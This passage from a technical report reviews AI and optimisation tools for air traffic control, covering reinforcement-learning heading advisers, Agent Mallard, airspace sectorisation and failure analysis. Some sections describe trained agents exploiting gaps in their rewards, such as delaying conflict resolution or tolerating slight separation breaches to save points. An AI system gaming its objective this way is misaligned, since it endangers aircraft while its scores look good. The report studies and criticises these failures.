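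An assessor can read all of this before looking at any test results. For example, the state doesn't describe a third aircraft, the wind or either aircraft's speed, so no amount of training could make the agent respond to them. The trained network is harder to read. It has only two layers of 64 units, which is small by modern standards, but its weights still don't show why it turned an aircraft left.

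Agents trained this way tend to make frequent small corrections. Without a penalty for frequent instructions, this one issued an average of 113 in a 30-minute run with two aircraft, often turning an aircraft left and then right to keep it on the exact centre of the route. Adding the penalty cut the average to 14.5. The penalty fades over the minute after an instruction, so the agent incurs the smallest penalty for a large turn by issuing several small ones in quick succession.

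Online action-stacking combines these bursts into single instructions. The software holds the aircraft's position fixed, updates the heading, and queries the network repeatedly until the network stops turning that aircraft. Seven instructions to turn right 10 degrees become one to turn right 70 degrees, which is what a controller would say. Stacking halved the average number of instructions per run to 7.2, with no change to the training.

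The agent only had to follow its route in those runs. When it also had to keep the two aircraft apart, it issued an average of 81 instructions per run, even with stacking, and lost separation in one run out of 100. A comparison agent with 37 possible actions issued 126 and lost separation in nine. The smaller set of actions seems to make training easier, although the comparison rests on one agent of each kind. But 81 instructions in half an hour is 2.7 a minute for two aircraft, while Swedish controllers in the Autoplanner trials set a ceiling of six a minute for a whole sector.

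Gaps in the reward are harder to notice than streams of corrections, because the agent's score still looks good. Carvell and colleagues criticise earlier work that penalised only actual losses of separation, since an agent could then score well while leaving every conflict until the last moment. Their own safety penalty uses the distance at which the aircraft would pass if neither turned again:

r = (distance now/150 − 1) × exp(−(passing distance/5)²)

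The two aircraft in the worked example start 62 miles apart. If they are on course to pass 4.95 miles apart, the agent loses 0.22 points per step, before weighting. The penalty falls to 0.17 at 5.57 miles and is close to zero at 10 miles. The formula sensibly encourages generous spacing, but the penalty does not increase sharply below the five-mile minimum. The agent could therefore allow a slight breach if avoiding it would lose enough points elsewhere. A separate check could prevent this, without retraining, by blocking any action predicted to breach the minimum.

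Many studies use a simpler task than real air traffic control. Carvell and colleagues describe agents that could change only speed or only heading, with all traffic at one level. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026), which concerns future air taxis and similar aircraft, still leaves heading and altitude changes to later work.

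*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to combine changes of heading, speed and level, with 27 options at each step. The agent can also keep several solutions available, so it can still choose a descent if weather blocks a right turn. In the densest simulated traffic, it had a success rate of 94.1% and about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method.

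The simulation was easier than real traffic in other ways. Aircraft moved exactly as the equations predicted, and there were only three flight levels. The agent could change speed by 50 knots in one step, although airliners at cruising height have little room to do so. It also received data on only the three nearest aircraft, which are not always the dangerous ones. B starts 62 miles from A, so three harmless flights on parallel tracks could easily be closer. The reward has no term for the number of instructions, so frequent, unnecessary instructions would not directly lower it.

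Unfamiliar traffic is a further risk. Pepper and colleagues warn that agents trained in a noise-free simulator can learn its exact trajectories and then do badly in real traffic. Training on more varied traffic helps. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of small aircraft flying over cities, the gap in performance between familiar and new traffic became negligible once training covered 10 to 15 scenarios. But the scenarios differed in how many aircraft flew each route and when they left, so an agent trained on them could still fail when a storm closes half the sector.

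### Learned spacing on final approach

Machine-learning tools that advise controllers have progressed further on final approach, where the task is much narrower. Aircraft line up for the runway, and the controller mainly needs to know how large a gap to leave between them. EUROCONTROL's spacing models address this problem.

A safe gap in seconds corresponds to different distances in different winds. Suppose the following aircraft must stay 90 seconds behind. At 140 knots over the ground, that requires a gap of 3.5 miles. In a headwind that cuts the speed to 120 knots, it requires only 3 miles, and using the shorter gap lets more aircraft land. But if the model predicts 120 knots and the aircraft flies at 140, a 3-mile gap puts it only 77 seconds behind.

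This error is easier to control than a bad heading. The model supplies a number rather than a manoeuvre, so engineers can set a minimum gap. Each landing also shows how far off the prediction was. Feedback is worse in en-route airspace, because once a controller has turned an aircraft, nobody finds out whether it would have come too close to the other one.

### Optimisation and solution-space planning

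An optimiser's objective can be inspected, but Kent and colleagues point out two practical difficulties. The search can take too long in busy traffic, and the resulting paths can look erratic to controllers even when they satisfy every constraint. Controllers prefer tidy, familiar manoeuvres, and that preference is hard to express as a formula.

Optimisers also tend to produce plans that only just meet their constraints. If a tool minimises delay while keeping aircraft at least five miles apart, its best plan will often have them pass at almost exactly five miles, where a 2% speed error is enough to break the limit.

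Solution-space planning automatically searches a map of safe moves like the one Maastricht's LORD display shows controllers. Zou and colleagues' planner divides the sector into 2.5-mile squares, marks those that an aircraft cannot reach without a conflict, and builds a route through the rest with up to five turning points. The route must also avoid sharp turns and keep the delay under five minutes. An assessor can display the blocked squares and follow the search step by step, though the study did not test whether this helps controllers understand the result.

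The hardest tests put 20 aircraft in a Dutch sector at once, all at the same level. Before planning, their straight routes could cross at around 100 points. The fastest version found conflict-free routes for 98.95% of aircraft, with an average delay of 15 seconds. Allowing only one turning point reduced the share to 91.25%. The planner left the remaining aircraft on their original routes, and these counted as failures.

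These are strong results for a simplified problem. The aircraft flew at constant speed, turned instantly and always followed their predicted paths. But they could not change level, which made the task harder than real control in one respect. Zou and colleagues suggest that controllers could add a buffer to the five-mile minimum to allow for uncertainty, which again raises the problem of choosing a margin.

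They also tested an objective that weights separation as well as delay. With 20 aircraft, it raised the average separation from 39 to 41 miles and the average delay from 13 to 74 seconds. The separation figure is an average over all pairs, most of which were never in danger, so it can rise even if the closest pair still passes at five miles.

The planner handles one aircraft at a time and treats the routes it has already planned as fixed, so aircraft late in the order have fewer routes available. In a typical scenario, one version of the method had a success rate 15 percentage points higher with the best of 50 random orders than with the worst. The fastest version can also miss a route that exists, because it stores only one way to reach each square. Controllers should therefore not assume from a "no route found" message that no route exists.

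### Agent Mallard

Kent and colleagues designed Agent Mallard, published in January 2026, to combine readable rules with a safety check by simulation. Its choice of manoeuvre is rule-based and involves no training, although it relies on BluebirdDT, which uses trained aircraft models. Its validation so far is preliminary.

Mallard works only in airspace with fixed, GPS-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 miles to either side of its centreline, so the two lanes are seven miles apart. If every aircraft stays within a mile of its lane, those in opposite lanes are at least five miles apart. The paper overstates this separation by calling it guaranteed, because the navigation standard involved, RNAV 1, requires one-mile accuracy for only 95% of flying time, and the calculation leaves no margin for larger errors.

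Every few seconds, Mallard simulates the aircraft in the sector and those due within 15 minutes, looking up to an hour ahead. Each aircraft has an efficient plan that ignores the other traffic. When the simulation shows a conflict, Mallard classifies it by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed, and looks up a ranked list of standard remedies. For two aircraft flying head-on along the same route at the same level, a typical first choice is to move each to the lane on its own left. Mallard inserts the change into both plans and simulates the whole sector again.

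The change may bring one of the two aircraft too close to a third. Mallard then tries the remedies for the new conflict as well. If none leads to a safe plan, it undoes the lane change and tries the next remedy for the original pair, such as having one aircraft descend. This backtracking search stops at the first plan that keeps every aircraft clear, so the plan may not be the best one. Until a conflict has passed, later changes can strengthen an earlier turn or climb but not reverse it, which prevents Mallard from sending an aircraft left, then right, then left again.

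The search makes at most three changes in a row on any line of attempts. The published algorithm counts every conflict it resolves towards this limit, even if the conflicts are unrelated. Four unrelated conflicts in the next hour could therefore make the search fail. Srivatsa and colleagues recorded 6 to 17 predicted conflicts an hour in their heavier traffic, although their airspace did not have Mallard's lanes. Kent and colleagues note that the limit can be higher, but each extra step multiplies the number of combinations to simulate. When the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

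A candidate plan has to work in several simulated futures, including one where everything goes as expected and others where the wind differs or pilots respond late. Mallard handles changes in timing by tying instructions to events rather than clock times. For example, "return to the route once the aircraft have passed each other" still works if a headwind delays one of them by a minute, but "return to the route at 14:23" may not.

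The harshest test assumes that radio contact fails and every aircraft continues on its last clearance for 15 minutes. Mallard treats any pair that would come too close as a conflict to resolve. Lanes make this test easier to pass because an aircraft in a lane follows a known path to the next route point, while an aircraft on a heading keeps going in that direction and may leave the sector or meet traffic that nobody planned for.

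UK controllers who walked through example cases found Mallard's logic broadly familiar. In simulation, it has resolved isolated conflicts from a small set of training scenarios without creating new conflicts. Kent and colleagues give no success rate, and a full trial is still to come. The early tests ran in BluebirdDT, the same simulator Mallard uses to check its plans. If BluebirdDT makes aircraft climb too quickly, Mallard will plan for the wrong climb rate and the test will still make the plan look safe.

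### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

Mallard's radio test applies the fail-safe technique that NATS trainees learn, in which aircraft stay apart even if they receive no further instructions. Instructors call this "ensuring separation". It is more demanding than "maintaining separation", which means only that no two aircraft come too close.

Suppose an aircraft climbing from 31,000 to 37,000 feet will cross the path of another cruising at 35,000. A tool predicts that the first will pass 36,000 feet before the two are within five miles of each other, so it suggests a clearance straight to 37,000. If the prediction is right, the aircraft stay apart, the climb is efficient and the controller needs to give only one instruction. But if the aircraft climbs more slowly, both could be at the same height as they cross, and the controller would have to notice and step in. Several of the Autoplanner's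 losses of separation followed this pattern.

A trained controller would be more likely to clear the aircraft to 34,000 feet and continue the climb after the crossing. This takes two instructions and uses some extra fuel. If the radio fails before the second instruction, or another pilot's transmission blocks it, the aircraft levels off 1,000 feet below the other and the two remain separated. A reward or objective based on delay and the number of instructions would favour the first plan.

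Two simulated agents showed the same weakness when instructors assessed them in a separate study at NATS by Carvell and colleagues. Hawk is rule-based and Falcon uses optimisation. Neither lost separation in its first assessment, so a test that counted only losses of separation would have given both a perfect score, but both got an unsatisfactory grade for safety. The assessor noted six occasions on which Hawk had failed to ensure separation and several scenarios in which Falcon had not ensured safety. Neither agent is learned, so the problem is not unique to machine learning.

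Designers can build the stricter standard into a tool as a test or as a penalty. Mallard searches for plans that pass its radio test, while the action-stacking agent loses points if its current headings lead to a close pass. The penalty is weaker than Mallard's test because other points can outweigh it, and it covers only two aircraft. Mallard's test stops after 15 minutes, and its reliability depends on how accurate the simulator's climb rates and winds are.

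Ensuring separation also makes aircraft level off more often, fly longer routes and take up airspace that other traffic could have used. In a crowded sector there may be no plan that stays safe for 15 minutes without another instruction. A controller can still work safely there as long as they know when the next instruction is due. A heading adviser could help by showing that time beside each suggestion, for example "turn left heading 240, next action needed within 6 minutes".

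## Tools that advise how to divide airspace into sectors

A sectorisation tool affects how many aircraft a controller has to handle, whereas a heading adviser helps the controller handle the aircraft already in the sector.

### Three ways to relieve an overloaded position

Suppose four sectors in a row, A to D, expect 14, 12, 18 and 9 flights in the next hour, and each controller position can handle at most 32. For simplicity, each flight counts only in the sector where it spends the most time. Two positions are enough, because one can handle A and B, with 26 flights, and the other C and D, with 27.

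A storm then pushes more traffic into C, raising its forecast to 26 flights. C and D together now have 35, three over the limit for one position. Two positions can take 64 flights and the total is only 61, but no division of the four sectors keeps both positions within the limit. Joining C to B gives at least 38 flights, and giving C its own position leaves 35 for the other.

The supervisor can split C from D and open a third position, which changes the loads to 26, 26 and 9. D's flights move to a new controller, and any aircraft crossing between C and D now needs a handover.

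Moving a boundary avoids the need for the third position. If four of C's flights spend most of their time in a strip along its western edge, giving that strip to B changes the loads to 30 and 31. The controller of A and B takes on the work and has to get used to a sector with a different shape.

A flow manager can also move flights instead of changing the sectors. Rerouting three of C's flights through B gives loads of 29 and 32. The controller of A and B again gets the extra work, and the three aircraft fly further. Holding the flights on the ground would move the work to a later hour, when it might cause another overload.

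In *A robust optimization approach for dynamic airspace configuration*, Lui, Lulli and colleagues (2025) use "configuration" to mean rearranging existing pieces of airspace and "sectorization" to mean drawing new ones freely, though they note that the definitions can overlap. An assessor should find out which of the two a tool does, because controllers know where conflicts tend to occur in an existing sector, but nobody has that experience of a new one.

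### What the third position costs

Where controllers work in pairs, as at Maastricht, a third position needs two more controllers, both qualified for the sector they take over. The team handing over D has to brief them on each aircraft, on agreements with neighbouring sectors and on any conflicts it is watching. If the briefing takes five minutes, it uses 20 minutes of working time across four people, half of it from the team that is about to be overloaded. If ten flights an hour cross between C and D, and each needs 20 seconds of radio calls and coordination, the handovers add more than three minutes of work an hour. Rejoining the sectors later requires another briefing.

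Controllers also need notice. If they take 15 minutes to return from a break and five more for the briefing, the supervisor has to decide at least 20 minutes before the traffic arrives. When the peak in C will last only 15 minutes, delaying three flights may be better.

### Predicting traffic and workload

Most sectorisation tools first predict the traffic and workload of every sector they might open, then search for the plan with the best score. The score depends on those predictions, so, as in routing, a better search cannot make up for bad ones.

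The simplest measure of workload is a flight count. An hourly entry count is how many flights will enter a sector in an hour, and an occupancy count is how many are inside it at once. Software has to recount for every combination of sectors, because a flight that crosses two sectors enters only once when they are combined.

Sector plans can miss short peaks in traffic if demand is measured too rarely. In *An Integer Programming approach to Dynamic Airspace Configuration*, Galeazzo, De Giovanni and colleagues (2024) used software to plan sectors for part of Madrid's airspace on five summer days in 2019. When the software used hourly demand measured only every 20 minutes, its plans appeared to have no overload. Checking the same plans every five minutes revealed overloads on all five days. With the five-minute data, the software found plans with no overload, even when it could change sectors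 only every 20 minutes.

Counts also treat all flights alike, although an aircraft climbing through a stream of arrivals usually needs more attention than one in level cruise. British centres use the Traffic Load Prediction Device, which gives a complexity score alongside its traffic counts for up to four hours ahead. The score is a weighted sum of factors such as the number of climbing aircraft, with fixed additions for known trouble spots. Henderson, Gould and colleagues (2025) found in *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* that this score had a correlation of 0.94 with the traffic count, so it adds little to the count.

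Henderson and colleagues tried to capture how aircraft affect one another. They used radar tracks and clearances from July to September 2019 in a sector above London where most aircraft are climbing or descending. Their model is a graph neural network, which learns from objects and the links between them. Each aircraft is an object, and two aircraft are linked if the ranges of levels they may occupy overlap. The network predicts how many heading, level and speed clearances the controller will issue to these aircraft in the next ten minutes.

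The software then removes one aircraft and predicts again. If the predicted total falls from 12 clearances to 9, the removed aircraft gets a demand score of 3. A supervisor could use these scores to see which flights make a sector difficult, though the researchers designed the model for research, not operational use.

On a week of traffic kept out of training, the network's predictions were off by 1.83 clearances on average. A simple rule that expects one clearance for each aircraft not yet cleared to its exit level was off by 3.44. Two standard methods that consider each aircraft separately did almost as well as the network, with errors of 1.86 and 1.87. The network had a clearer advantage in the busiest tenth of cases, where its typical prediction was 2 clearances too low, compared with almost 4 for the standard methods. Henderson and colleagues suggest that this was because they trained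 the network on extra examples of busy traffic, a step that does not depend on the graph.

Ten minutes is too short for the staffing decision in the example. The training data also leaves out early mornings and evenings, when one controller usually handled this sector and another one together. The model was therefore trained on hardly any examples of the combined sector that a supervisor would be asking about.

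New boundaries pose a harder problem, because there are no records of controllers working in the new sectors. *HARMONIsed network through smart technology and Collaboration*, a summary in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, describes how the Italian provider ENAV faced this problem in HARMONIC, a project to join sector planning with flow management. ENAV's team simulated traffic over Milan with different storms and military areas, using two days of flight schedules from 2023 and adding up to 150% more flights. A workload formula gave each controller task a weight in seconds. A neural network then learned to estimate the resulting workload from the flights, the sector's shape and the blocked areas.

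The network takes time to train, but it can then score a candidate sector without running a new simulation. This makes it practical to combine learning with a search over many plans, an approach De Cauwer also presents in *Science behind Dynamic Airspace Configuration*.

### Searching for a workable plan

Lui and colleagues score a plan by how far traffic exceeds capacity. A configuration is one complete way of dividing the airspace. At any time, its excess is:

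excess = Σ max(demand − capacity, 0), added up over all its sectors

In the example, the two-position plan scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the three-position plan scores 0. The six spare places at A and B do not cancel the overload at C and D, because one controller cannot use another's spare capacity. The software adds up each plan's excess across the day and picks the plan with the lowest total.

This score does not measure balance, so loads of 32 and 9 count the same as loads of 21 and 20. It also counts ten excess flights at one position the same as one excess flight at each of ten positions. Lui and colleagues recognise that concentrated overloads cause longer delays, and suggest giving large overloads more weight. Squaring each excess, for instance, would raise the first of those two scores from 10 to 100 and leave the second at 10.

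A plan also has to meet requirements that have nothing to do with capacity:

| Requirement | How software can express it | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced workload | A limit on the gap between the busiest and quietest positions | One controller struggles beside another with little to do |
| Enough staff | A maximum number of sectors for each part of the shift | The plan needs people who are off duty |
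| Qualified staff | A match between open sectors and the controllers on duty | Enough people are present, but none may work in D |
| Workable boundaries | A minimum distance between boundaries and busy crossing points | A conflict straddles two sectors |
| Time between changes | A minimum life for each configuration | Controllers spend too much time on briefings |
| Few handovers | A minimum time in each sector, or a penalty for each crossing | A pilot calls a new controller and leaves almost at once |

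Software can treat each requirement as a firm limit that every plan must meet, or as a term in the score that gains elsewhere can outweigh, like the penalties in routing tools. A survey, *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013), includes examples of both. A 2010 method by Xue puts everything in the score, so better balance can make up for flights that cross a sector too briefly. A 2011 method by Jägare sets firm limits on crossing time and on the distance from boundaries.

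The rules in Lui and colleagues' Madrid study are fairly realistic. They allow at most seven sectors in the early morning and late evening. In larger configurations, a change must keep at least half the existing sectors and may not add or remove more than three. But the rules do not cover which controllers are qualified for which sectors, so a supervisor would still have to check that.

Tree search builds a plan one group of sectors at a time and abandons it as soon as it cannot work. In the example, B and C together already have 38 flights, so the software can drop every plan that joins them. This saves a lot of work when there are many sectors, because a row of four can be divided in 8 ways and a row of 20 in more than half a million. Lui and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gianazza, in which a neural network estimated workload and a tree search combined blocks of airspace. The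 software reconsidered the sectors whenever workload came too close to an upper or lower limit.

The Madrid study avoids most of this search by choosing from 285 ready-made configurations. The software treats each configuration in each five-minute period as a point on a map, with links for the permitted changes. The best plan for the day is the path with the least total excess, which the software finds much as a navigation program finds the shortest road. An 18-hour plan took 20 seconds on average. The path search uses no machine learning and always finds the best-scoring plan that the rules allow.

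It can also plan for a forecast that is too low. Lui and colleagues let demand rise by up to 20% in a chosen number of five-minute periods, then picked the plan with the least excess in the worst case. For 3 August 2024, one of Madrid's worst days that month for delays, the total excess was 2,341 with no allowance for higher demand, or about 11 flights over the limit at any moment. It was 3,181 if demand could rise in 20 periods and 4,884 if it could rise all day. In random simulations of that day, the cautious plans did slightly worse when traffic stayed near the forecast and better when it did not. Cautious plans also need more staff. The most cautious plans for the month opened an 11-sector configuration about 42 times instead of 35.

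Designers often use evolutionary search to draw new sector boundaries because there is no ready-made list of options. The software scores a batch of candidate boundaries, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. In *Dynamic airspace sectorisation for flight-centric operations*, Gerdes, Temme and Schultz (2018) first grouped flights into traffic patterns and then used this kind of search to fit sectors around them. Evolutionary search does not guarantee the best plan, and two runs may produce different plans, so the provider needs to store the plan it assessed as well as the program that made it.

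Reinforcement learning suits problems in which each decision limits the next, as when a supervisor opens a sector and must then keep it open for 20 minutes. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes air traffic management as this kind of problem. But among the European projects covered here, only ASTRA reports using reinforcement learning to choose actions, and those actions change the flights rather than the sectors.

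A learned model can replace the search. Dhodapkar, Smidt and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control*, trained a classifier to choose one of 25 rectangular grids for a block of US airspace from features of its traffic. It made the same choice as an exhaustive search 91% of the time, in under a millisecond. The 91% may be too high, because 25,000 of the 65,000 examples were artificial variations on others and apparently went into both the training and test sets. Matching the search is also useful only to the extent that the search's score, which combines uneven traffic, handovers and aircraft pairs at risk, identifies good grids.

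Dhodapkar and colleagues then simulated a future system in which aircraft agree among themselves who may enter each sector. With real New York traffic, the coarsest grid had the fewest near-collisions, because approaching aircraft mostly stayed in one sector. It had the most with artificial traffic. The researchers later recommend a medium grid because the coarsest had the highest rate of near-collisions, which contradicts their New York result. A supervisor can safely conclude only that smaller sectors are not always safer. They reduce the traffic in each sector but add boundaries where two aircraft can be under different control.

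### Which tools operational staff have tried

SESAR, the European partnership for air traffic research, developed the most widely used tool, which groups and splits existing sectors as demand changes. It isn't described as using machine learning. Supervisors and flow managers used it in trials to choose sectors and plan staffing. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *More efficient airspace management*, capacity rose by 10% in peak periods and delayed flights fell by 5%. Providers have introduced the tool in more than 30 countries. This is good evidence that staff can work with automated advice on sectors, but it doesn't show how a machine-learning forecast of workload would perform.

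SMARTS, which is unrelated to the FAA's similarly named SMART, covers every step from traffic forecast to sector plan. CORDIS's *Smart sectors* describes a machine-learning component that groups past traffic into flows. The rest of the system mostly uses optimisation. Planners define small building blocks of airspace months or years ahead, and the software combines them into sectors between several months and six to eight hours before use, according to the project's own site, SMARTS. The project's sector-design model, described in *Airspace Sector Design* (2024), aims to balance workloads and fit sector boundaries to the main flows.

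In June 2025 the Spanish research centre CRIDA tested the combined system for three days with NATS and flow managers from ENAIRE, Spain's air traffic provider (SMARTS, 2025). *SMARTS solution for airspace design and configuration* (Lema-Esposto, De Urrengoechea et al., 2025) reports that the system balanced workload and made better use of capacity on Madrid traffic from 2023. Flow managers can judge whether a plan looks sensible and fits a shift, but only tactical controllers who handle traffic in a new sector can tell the provider whether it is comfortable to work in.

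HARMONIC builds on earlier work in which people ran simulated operations. SINTEF's *PJ09.W2.S44 Exercise 05* (2022) describes a real-time simulation of Milan's upper sectors using traffic from two busy days in July 2019. The wider programme also ran its tools in shadow operation, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. Participants concluded that sectors very different from the existing ones work poorly because controllers have no experience of them, so ENAV built its new sectors from parts of old ones. These earlier exercises are not evidence for the new workload network. ENAV scheduled a real-time simulation of the learned version for May 2025, after the period covered by CORDIS's project summary.

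ISLAND is the most ambitious of these projects. It set out to supply airspace capacity on demand, using machine learning and several forms of shared or remote control centres, according to CORDIS's *AI and machine learning for on-demand air traffic services*. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ISLAND* lists a budget of €21.4 million and an end date of May 2026. CORDIS reports that after 18 months the partners had written working methods, carried out preliminary assessments of safety and human performance, and begun building prototypes. They planned trials for the last three quarters of 2025, but these plans and the preliminary assessments do not establish that the tools work.

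ASTRA is designed to avoid opening another sector. Its software predicts flights up to an hour ahead, groups those likely to need a lot of attention and tracks each group over time. A reinforcement-learning agent then proposes changes to the route, level or timing of particular aircraft. CORDIS's *AI-enabled tactical FMP hotspot prediction and resolution* reports that flow managers validated mock-ups of the screens in October 2024. They judged the design of the interface, so their approval is not evidence that the agent's proposals are good.

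The agent ranks its proposals by probability, which CORDIS presents as an aid to understanding them. In a reinforcement-learning agent, an action's probability normally reflects how strongly training favours it, but a flow manager could easily misread it as the chance that the action will work. An action with a probability of 90% might still fail half the time in unfamiliar traffic.

The sector assistant in AI4REALNET uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, in an interactive form that gives a person some control over the result. CMA-ES draws candidate solutions at random around a current best guess, then shifts and reshapes the range it draws from towards the candidates that score well. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers work up to September 2025, describes the assistant and a separate test protocol but reports no trial of the assistant with supervisors or flow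 managers.

### How sector advice goes wrong

A workload model can misjudge how hard controllers are working even when its training records are accurate. For example, one controller might study a difficult crossing for a minute and solve it with a single early heading instruction, while a colleague might wait and then need six clearances. A model trained on clearance counts would treat the first controller's work as easy, and a supervisor who trusted it might leave a demanding sector combined with another.

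Henderson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that three or four clearances in ten minutes could mean routine traffic or an intricate solution. They also report that their model's scores follow the number of clearances more closely than older measures do, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.76 for the British complexity score. This is weak evidence that the model measures effort better, because they trained it to predict clearances. They suggest asking controllers which aircraft matter in a given situation, which would provide a check outside the model.

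ENAV's labels have a different weakness. They come from a formula, so even a network that predicted them perfectly would only reproduce the formula. If the formula leaves out the time controllers spend watching a conflict that never needs a clearance, so will the network. Asking controllers to rate their workload during a real-time trial could reveal this omission, but comparing the network with the simulation cannot.

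Forecasts can also change the traffic they predict. Suppose a tool predicts 35 flights for C and D, and a flow manager delays five of them, so 30 arrive. The records now show an error of five flights, although the forecast may have been right. If the supplier retrains the model on days like this, it may learn that such traffic produces 30 flights. The next time, the tool gives no warning, nobody delays any flights and all 35 arrive.

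To prevent this, the provider needs to record every delay, reroute and sector change, and train the model to predict demand before any intervention. Some uncertainty will remain, because nobody can observe how many flights would have arrived without the delays. Days without interventions would make a cleaner test, but most of them have little traffic. The same forecast can also mislead two flow managers. If both see spare capacity in B on the original day and each reroutes four flights there, A and B together go from 26 flights to 34.

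Another problem is that software can change the sectors too often. With actual 2019 traffic, the plans from Galeazzo and colleagues changed configuration 32 to 35 times a day. Each configuration stayed open for at least 20 minutes, but the software could switch between any two, however different. If each change required a briefing that used 20 minutes of controllers' time, as in the example, 35 changes would use nearly 12 hours.

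Their plans also needed fewer sectors on average than Madrid used (about 4.3 instead of 4.8), but more at the peak (7 or 8 instead of 6). A manager who cut staff based on the average would not have enough people for the busiest hours.

Under Lui and colleagues' stricter rules, the software made more changes than Madrid's staff on one of the three days studied in August 2024, and usually fewer on the other two. The staff made 22, 24 and 27 changes on those days. Because the real sectors differed from those in the study, the comparison covers only the number of changes and does not show that the software would have reduced overloads. ENAV's method discourages change more directly, by allowing a new plan at most once an hour and giving worse scores to plans that differ more from the previous one.

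The most dangerous forecast errors affect several sectors at once. Forecasts for different sectors rely on the same flight plans, weather forecast and trajectory predictions, so one mistake can affect all of them. When Galeazzo and colleagues raised demand at the day's main peak by 30%, as many as four sectors were over capacity at once, even though the software had planned for the extra traffic. Real staff would be worse off if the increase were unexpected.

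Suppose the storm adds eight flights to B as well as to C. A and B together now have 34 flights, and C and D together have 35. Splitting only one pair leaves the other over its limit, and joining B to C would be even worse. The supervisor therefore has to split both pairs, which takes four positions instead of two, so one spare team is not enough.

A planner can underestimate this risk by treating the sectors as independent. If each of two sectors has a 10% chance of overload, the chance that both are overloaded is 1% when the causes are unrelated, but it could be as high as 10% when the same storm causes both. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Dynamic airspace configuration* presents flexible sectors as a way to reduce the danger from mass diversions, which happen when airspace or airports close. Such days are rare in the training data, yet a supervisor is most likely to need several extra sectors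 at once on those days. A spare team sized from ordinary forecast errors will probably be too small for them.

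## Working out what a wrong or missing output would do

In a failure analysis, the analyst traces a tool's output through the service that depends on it, asking who receives the output, what they do next, what could catch an error and how long that would take. A supervisor who learns two hours ahead that a traffic forecast was too low can arrange another team of controllers, but with ten minutes' notice there may be nobody available.

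### Four kinds of failure

Suppose software predicts how fast a departing airliner will climb, and flow managers use the prediction to estimate when the flight will reach 24,500 feet and enter Maastricht's airspace. The aircraft's actual climb rate will be 2,000 feet a minute.

| Failure | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | No prediction arrives | The receiving software finds nothing to use |
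| Late | The prediction arrives after the software needed it | A timer |
| Detectably wrong | 20,000 feet a minute | A range check |
| Plausibly wrong | 1,500 feet a minute | Usually nothing, until the aircraft climbs |

A climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute looks normal, but it puts the aircraft at 24,500 feet after 16 minutes instead of 12. At 360 knots, the aircraft covers about 24 miles in those four minutes. The traffic count would omit the flight from a Maastricht sector it had already entered, and nobody looking at the count would have a reason to question it.

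The other failures are easier to handle because once a timer or range check catches a late or absurd prediction, the software can treat it as missing and calculate a replacement.

Failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and works forward to the effect on the service. Degraded-mode analysis works backwards from a poor state of the service, such as wrong traffic counts, to everything that could cause it. FMEA was developed for physical parts, and Stroeve and colleagues point out that it has known limits for software, AI and human factors. Records of past failures give a failure rate for a part that wears out, such as a pump. A trained network instead gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same input, so its failure rate depends on which flights it has to handle.

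### EUROCONTROL's climb and descent model

EUROCONTROL applied both methods to a neural network that predicts climb and descent rates. *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) sets out the analysis, which EASA includes as a worked case in its Concept Paper. The analysis is a safety support assessment because EUROCONTROL, acting here as Europe's network manager, supplies a service to control centres. The project was exploratory, and the document's section for evidence that each requirement had been met was still blank. The case therefore illustrates the methods but doesn't establish that the network is safe.

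The network helps build a "4D trajectory", which gives a flight's expected position, height and time along its route. The older method takes climb rates from BADA, EUROCONTROL's table of aircraft performance. Real climbs often differ from the table, partly because nobody knows an aircraft's take-off mass a few hours before departure. The network instead learns from flights between January 2018 and September 2020. Its ten inputs are the aircraft's type and registration, the airline, the positions of both airports, the day of the year, the altitude band and the climb rate in the filed flight profile. They do not include mass or wind, although the distance to the destination gives some indication of the fuel load.

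The predicted rate goes to Curtain, an existing program that builds the trajectory. Airline dispatchers, controllers, flow managers and the network manager's own staff receive or rely on the result. EASA roughly estimates 300 million trajectories for a normal day of 30,000 flights, or 10,000 per flight. Krastev notes that people can check whether a trajectory is realistic, but at that volume they can look at only a tiny fraction.

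Once an aircraft is airborne, a radar position report that differs from its predicted trajectory can trigger a new calculation, so an error in the predicted climb may last only minutes after take-off. This is little help to a flow manager planning three hours ahead, because many of the flights in the forecast are still on the ground.

### Six degraded modes

Krastev traces failures of the network or Curtain to six degraded modes, which EUROCONTROL had already defined for its three services.

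| Service | Some output is wrong | The whole service stops |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | DGM10: incorrect or partial flight plan data | DGM06 |
| Flow management | DGM15: incorrect demand figures or balancing of demand and capacity | DGM11 |
| Transponder codes | DGM19: incorrect code assignment | DGM17 |

The column depends on how many trajectories are affected. An error in one or a few is classed as a problem with the service's integrity, while an error in "several to many or all" is classed as a problem with its availability.

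The transponder row shows why it is worth tracing an output through each system that uses it. Controllers' systems use a four-digit code to match each radar target to a flight. There are only 4,096 codes, so flights have to share them, and the allocation system uses predicted trajectories to keep flights with the same code apart. A bad climb rate could, in principle, contribute to a wrong label on a tactical controller's screen, even though the network plays no part in separating aircraft. Technical, development and safety specialists attended the analysis sessions. The list of attendees includes no working controller, dispatcher or flow manager, who might have known of other ways an error could spread.

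On 3 April 2018, EUROCONTROL's Enhanced Tactical Flow Management System (ETFMS) failed completely. *Thousands of flights delayed in Eurocontrol glitch* (DW, 2018) reported that around half of the 29,500 flights expected that day faced possible delay. EUROCONTROL said the failure cut network capacity by about 10% and had no direct effect on air traffic control (Aviation24.be, *Eurocontrol's Enhanced Tactical Flow Management System failure*). The outage was disruptive, but it was obvious, so staff could respond by restricting traffic. Staff would have no such prompt to act if ETFMS kept running but produced wrong demand figures.

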